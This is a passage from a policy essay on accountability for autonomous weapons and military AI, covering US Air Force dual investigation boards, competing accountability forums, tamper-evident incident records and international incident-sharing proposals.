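Verdiesen leaves social accountability out of the feedback system because it cannot lead to sanctions. That is a good reason not to treat a newspaper as a forum, but newspapers, campaigners and survivors should still be able to submit reports to the system, because they may have the first evidence that an inquiry is needed. A better rule would require a formal forum to register any outside report that gives a place, a date and some checkable evidence, and to reply by a fixed deadline. The forum would receive some false or hostile claims, but it could dismiss many of them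 quickly by checking them against the weapon's records.

Campaign groups also press for general rules, with less direct results. Amnesty and its allies did not get the treaty negotiations they wanted from the November 2026 conference in Geneva. Afterwards, the director of Stop Killer Robots warned that postponing a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk", according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Such groups can keep a subject on the agenda but cannot make a government sign a treaty. Amnesty's satellite analysis would be more useful to an investigator than its call for a treaty.

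### Separate inquiries for learning and blame

Suppose an operator admits, "I had stopped checking the drone because it was always right." Engineers could use that answer to redesign the operator's screen, but a prosecutor or supervisor could use it against the operator. An operator who expects this may never tell the engineers that the checks had stopped.

The US Air Force deals with this conflict by running two investigations after a serious accident.

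| | Safety investigation board | Accident investigation board |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing another accident | A public account, and evidence for legal or disciplinary use |
| Testimony | Confidential if the board promises this to a witness | Open to use as evidence |
| Report | Factual part, plus a restricted part with the analysis and protected testimony | Public |

The safety board has about thirty days, according to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025). It spends the first week to ten days gathering facts and interviewing witnesses, and the next two weeks working out findings and recommendations. It then briefs the commander who ordered the investigation, who can accept the report or ask for more work. The accident board receives the full factual part and includes it in its report. Air Combat Command gives no time limit for the accident board.

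The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) allows investigators to promise confidentiality to a witness who seems reluctant to speak frankly, but not to all witnesses routinely. They can make the same promise to the manufacturer's representatives. A witness who lies loses the protection. The Air Force may not use protected information to discipline anyone, block a promotion or decide who is liable for damages.

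The rules also bar commanders from using a safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation. But if safety investigators find evidence that a crime helped cause the accident, they must stop at once and notify the commander and the safety centre's lawyers. The commander then decides whether and when they may continue, so a criminal case can delay the search for a technical fault.

These rules contain something close to the link from review to design that Verdiesen found missing. The manager responsible for a weapon must review the final evaluation of an accident and start any necessary changes to the equipment or its manuals. If investigators discover a critical danger, the manager must be told before the inquiry ends. The manufacturer's engineers can see restricted findings when they need them to correct a defect, but its lawyers and public relations staff cannot. The rules do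 not prove that managers carry out their duties, but they do identify who has failed when those duties are not carried out.

### What the separation costs

A bereaved family can read the accident board's report but not the safety board's conclusions about the cause. If the family sues the manufacturer, it can obtain the factual material but may have to pay its own experts to work out what the safety board has already concluded. American courts have accepted this arrangement. According to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*, the Supreme Court in 1984 called the protection of confidential testimony a "well-recognized" privilege and confirmed that freedom of information law did not require the testimony's release.

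The public explanation may also be incomplete. Members of the accident board can see the restricted findings only after the Air Force has approved their own report, and then only if they need the information for safety. No one may give technical advice to both boards about the same accident. That rule is manageable for a common aircraft engine, but only one small team may understand a new targeting model's software well enough to help.

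Secrecy can also get in the way of learning. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that after a rise in ground accidents, the Air Force introduced annual training so that maintenance crews could receive the full findings, provided they first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Before this training, people who might have repeated a mistake had not been getting the full explanation of it.

The Air Force's chief of safety, quoted by Kirtland Air Force Base, argues that the protection gives personnel confidence in the process. This is plausible, but the Air Force benefits from the secrecy, and the chief gives no estimate of how much testimony would be lost without the protection.

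Civil aviation in the United States uses a different compromise. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes relevant testimony and its conclusions about the cause, but courts may not admit its report as evidence, according to a joint instruction from the U.S. Air Force (2004). Applied to a drone attack, this would give the victim's family an explanation without giving them a report they could use as evidence in court. However, operators would probably speak less freely, and the armed forces would still want to withhold details that could help an enemy.

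None of these procedures is specific to autonomous weapons. The U.S. Air Force counts uncrewed aircraft as aircraft, and its safety boards can promise confidentiality after accidents with guided missiles and after friendly fire. An older Air Force instruction on accident boards also covers uncrewed aircraft and missiles. Both kinds of board could therefore investigate a drone that crashed or attacked American troops.

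The rules fit less well when a drone kills a goatherd and lands undamaged, because the Air Force normally assigns the investigation to the command that lost people or property. The rules also exempt drones lost after a commander knowingly accepted the risk, requiring only a short email to the chief of safety. The Air Force could close the first gap by treating every suspected wrongful attack as an accident that needs a safety board. Confidentiality could then look like impunity, so the separate legal inquiry would have to remain open to evidence from survivors.

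### Too many forums, or none

Even with separate inquiries, a ministry may face demands that it cannot satisfy at the same time. In *Pathologies of Accountability*, Koppell (2005) distinguishes five meanings of accountability: transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. He calls it "multiple accountabilities disorder" when an organisation gets into trouble because people expect different things of it in the name of accountability. He studied ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names.

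A defence ministry with a faulty drone could easily develop the same disorder. Reporters want it to publish the operator's statement (transparency), while the victims want compensation and punishment (liability). Parliament wants the drone grounded and expects the ministry to obey (controllability). The ministry's lawyers want it to follow procedure (responsibility), and soldiers clearing a road want the drone overhead tomorrow (responsiveness). Publishing the statement could damage a trial, and grounding the drone could cost soldiers their lives. A ministry that gives in to each demand in turn may keep changing its policy without repairing the drone.

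Adding forums can reduce the number of faults caught if each forum makes less effort because the others exist. Suppose four forums each have a 70% chance of taking up an incident, independently of one another. All four will miss it about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). If reduced effort lowers each forum's chance to 30%, all four will miss it 24% of the time (0.7⁴), while a single forum with a 90% chance would miss it only 10% of the time. Real forums are also not independent, because several may rely on the same after-action report.

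Dickinson concedes that administrative accountability depends on officials being willing to pursue it. Officials may be less willing if they can leave the matter to a prosecutor, and MPs may wait for both to act. A government could reduce this risk by naming a lead forum for each incident and setting a date for the others to take over if it has produced nothing.

The people involved in the Minab strike also seem to have relied on one another. Some US personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, while Palantir said it was "not responsible for the underlying data". An optional procedure existed for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anybody used it. After the attack became known, Palantir built tools to re-check the intelligence and flag inconsistencies. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* reports that US Central Command has also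 tightened its procedures and expanded AI checks, but it is a weak source for a military claim. If the report is right, a named person should have to respond to each warning. Otherwise, staff may trust the new software as some reportedly trusted Maven.

### A record that several forums could use

Forums could avoid some repeated work and some disputes by using the same technical record. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials blamed the strike on the people who maintained the target lists. Later accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry emphasise reliance on AI. Both explanations may be right, since one group could have left an old entry in place while another expected software to catch it. A record of which images each reviewer opened, for how long, and what warnings appeared would settle much of the question.

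For an autonomous drone, the record would need at least the following entries.

| Entry | Question it helps answer | Who would need it most |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Do current drones have the same fault? | Weapons reviewers and the manufacturer |
| Sensor images and target data, with dates | What did the drone detect, and was its information current? | Auditors and engineers |
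| Confidence scores and the formula that combined them | Why did the object meet the criteria for attack? | Auditors and engineers |
| Human commands and screen displays, with times | Could anyone have stopped the attack? | Military supervisors and prosecutors |
| Log of access, changes and deletions | Has anyone altered the evidence? | Courts and auditors |

Few of these readers need the full record. A parliamentary committee could examine a summary in confidence and ask technical staff with security clearance to check it against the original. The victim's family should at least learn when the attack happened, what the drone mistook their relative for, and whether a person approved the attack.

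An outside body could check for tampering without seeing any secrets. When the drone's data reached the base, a computer would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The ministry would send the hash to the audit office the same day. If investigators later received the file, they could recalculate the hash and compare it with the audit office's copy. Even if the file were lost, the hash would prove that it had existed, which might have prompted a more careful search for the missing Hawija video.

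Operators may worry that the record will be used against them. The Air Force's rules offer a reasonable boundary: investigators' analysis and protected testimony are confidential, but animations made only from recorder data are not. With the same boundary, every authorised inquiry would have access to machine records, and only what people said about those records would be confidential.

### Reporting incidents to other states

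A fault in one country's weapon may also exist in another's. Modern Diplomacy's *Publicizing the Bugs, Malfunctions, Failures, and Locations of Lethal AWS* (2024) proposes that the United States publish its autonomous weapons' failures and where they happened. It concedes that this has drawbacks but argues that the United States accepted similar ones in nuclear arms treaties.

Other proposals would have governments inform one another. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, suggested standards for sharing information and sending notifications about military AI. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to the same think tank to study an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement". One participant at the resulting workshop thought people had spent more hours on such measures that day than on all previous days combined. *Trust by Design?* (2025),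 a policy brief, proposes joint verification as well as notification and describes both as urgent between the United States and China.

These proposals are mainly meant to prevent an accident from starting or widening a war, which requires different information from repairing a weapon. A government whose patrol boat has been hit needs to know within hours that the attack was a mistake. It also needs the time and place, but may not care about the software. An engineer in a third country needs to know what caused the accident, but not where it happened. States could therefore send a quick notice to the affected government and, months later, a technical summary to everyone who uses similar weapons.

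The need for secrecy is a serious objection to both. A location can reveal where a weapon is deployed, and an enemy can use a description of the fault to work out how to deceive it. A government might also call a deliberate attack a malfunction, and other states could hardly check that claim without access to its records. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, writes that a perceived trade-off between security and legal or ethical aims has contributed to the deadlock over rules for military AI.

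The technical summary is easier to protect. Before circulating lessons from a restricted safety report internally, the Air Force can remove the date, location, serial numbers, names, protected testimony and anything else that identifies the accident. It acknowledges that some well-known accidents can still be recognized. States could remove the same details from a summary and wait to share it until they had corrected the fault.

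Allies that use the same weapon would be the most likely to begin sharing information about its faults, since each has an interest in what the others find. NATO already has standard agreements on exchanging flight safety information and on investigating accidents with military aircraft, missiles and uncrewed systems. Its members could extend these agreements to wrongful attacks in which the weapon was undamaged.
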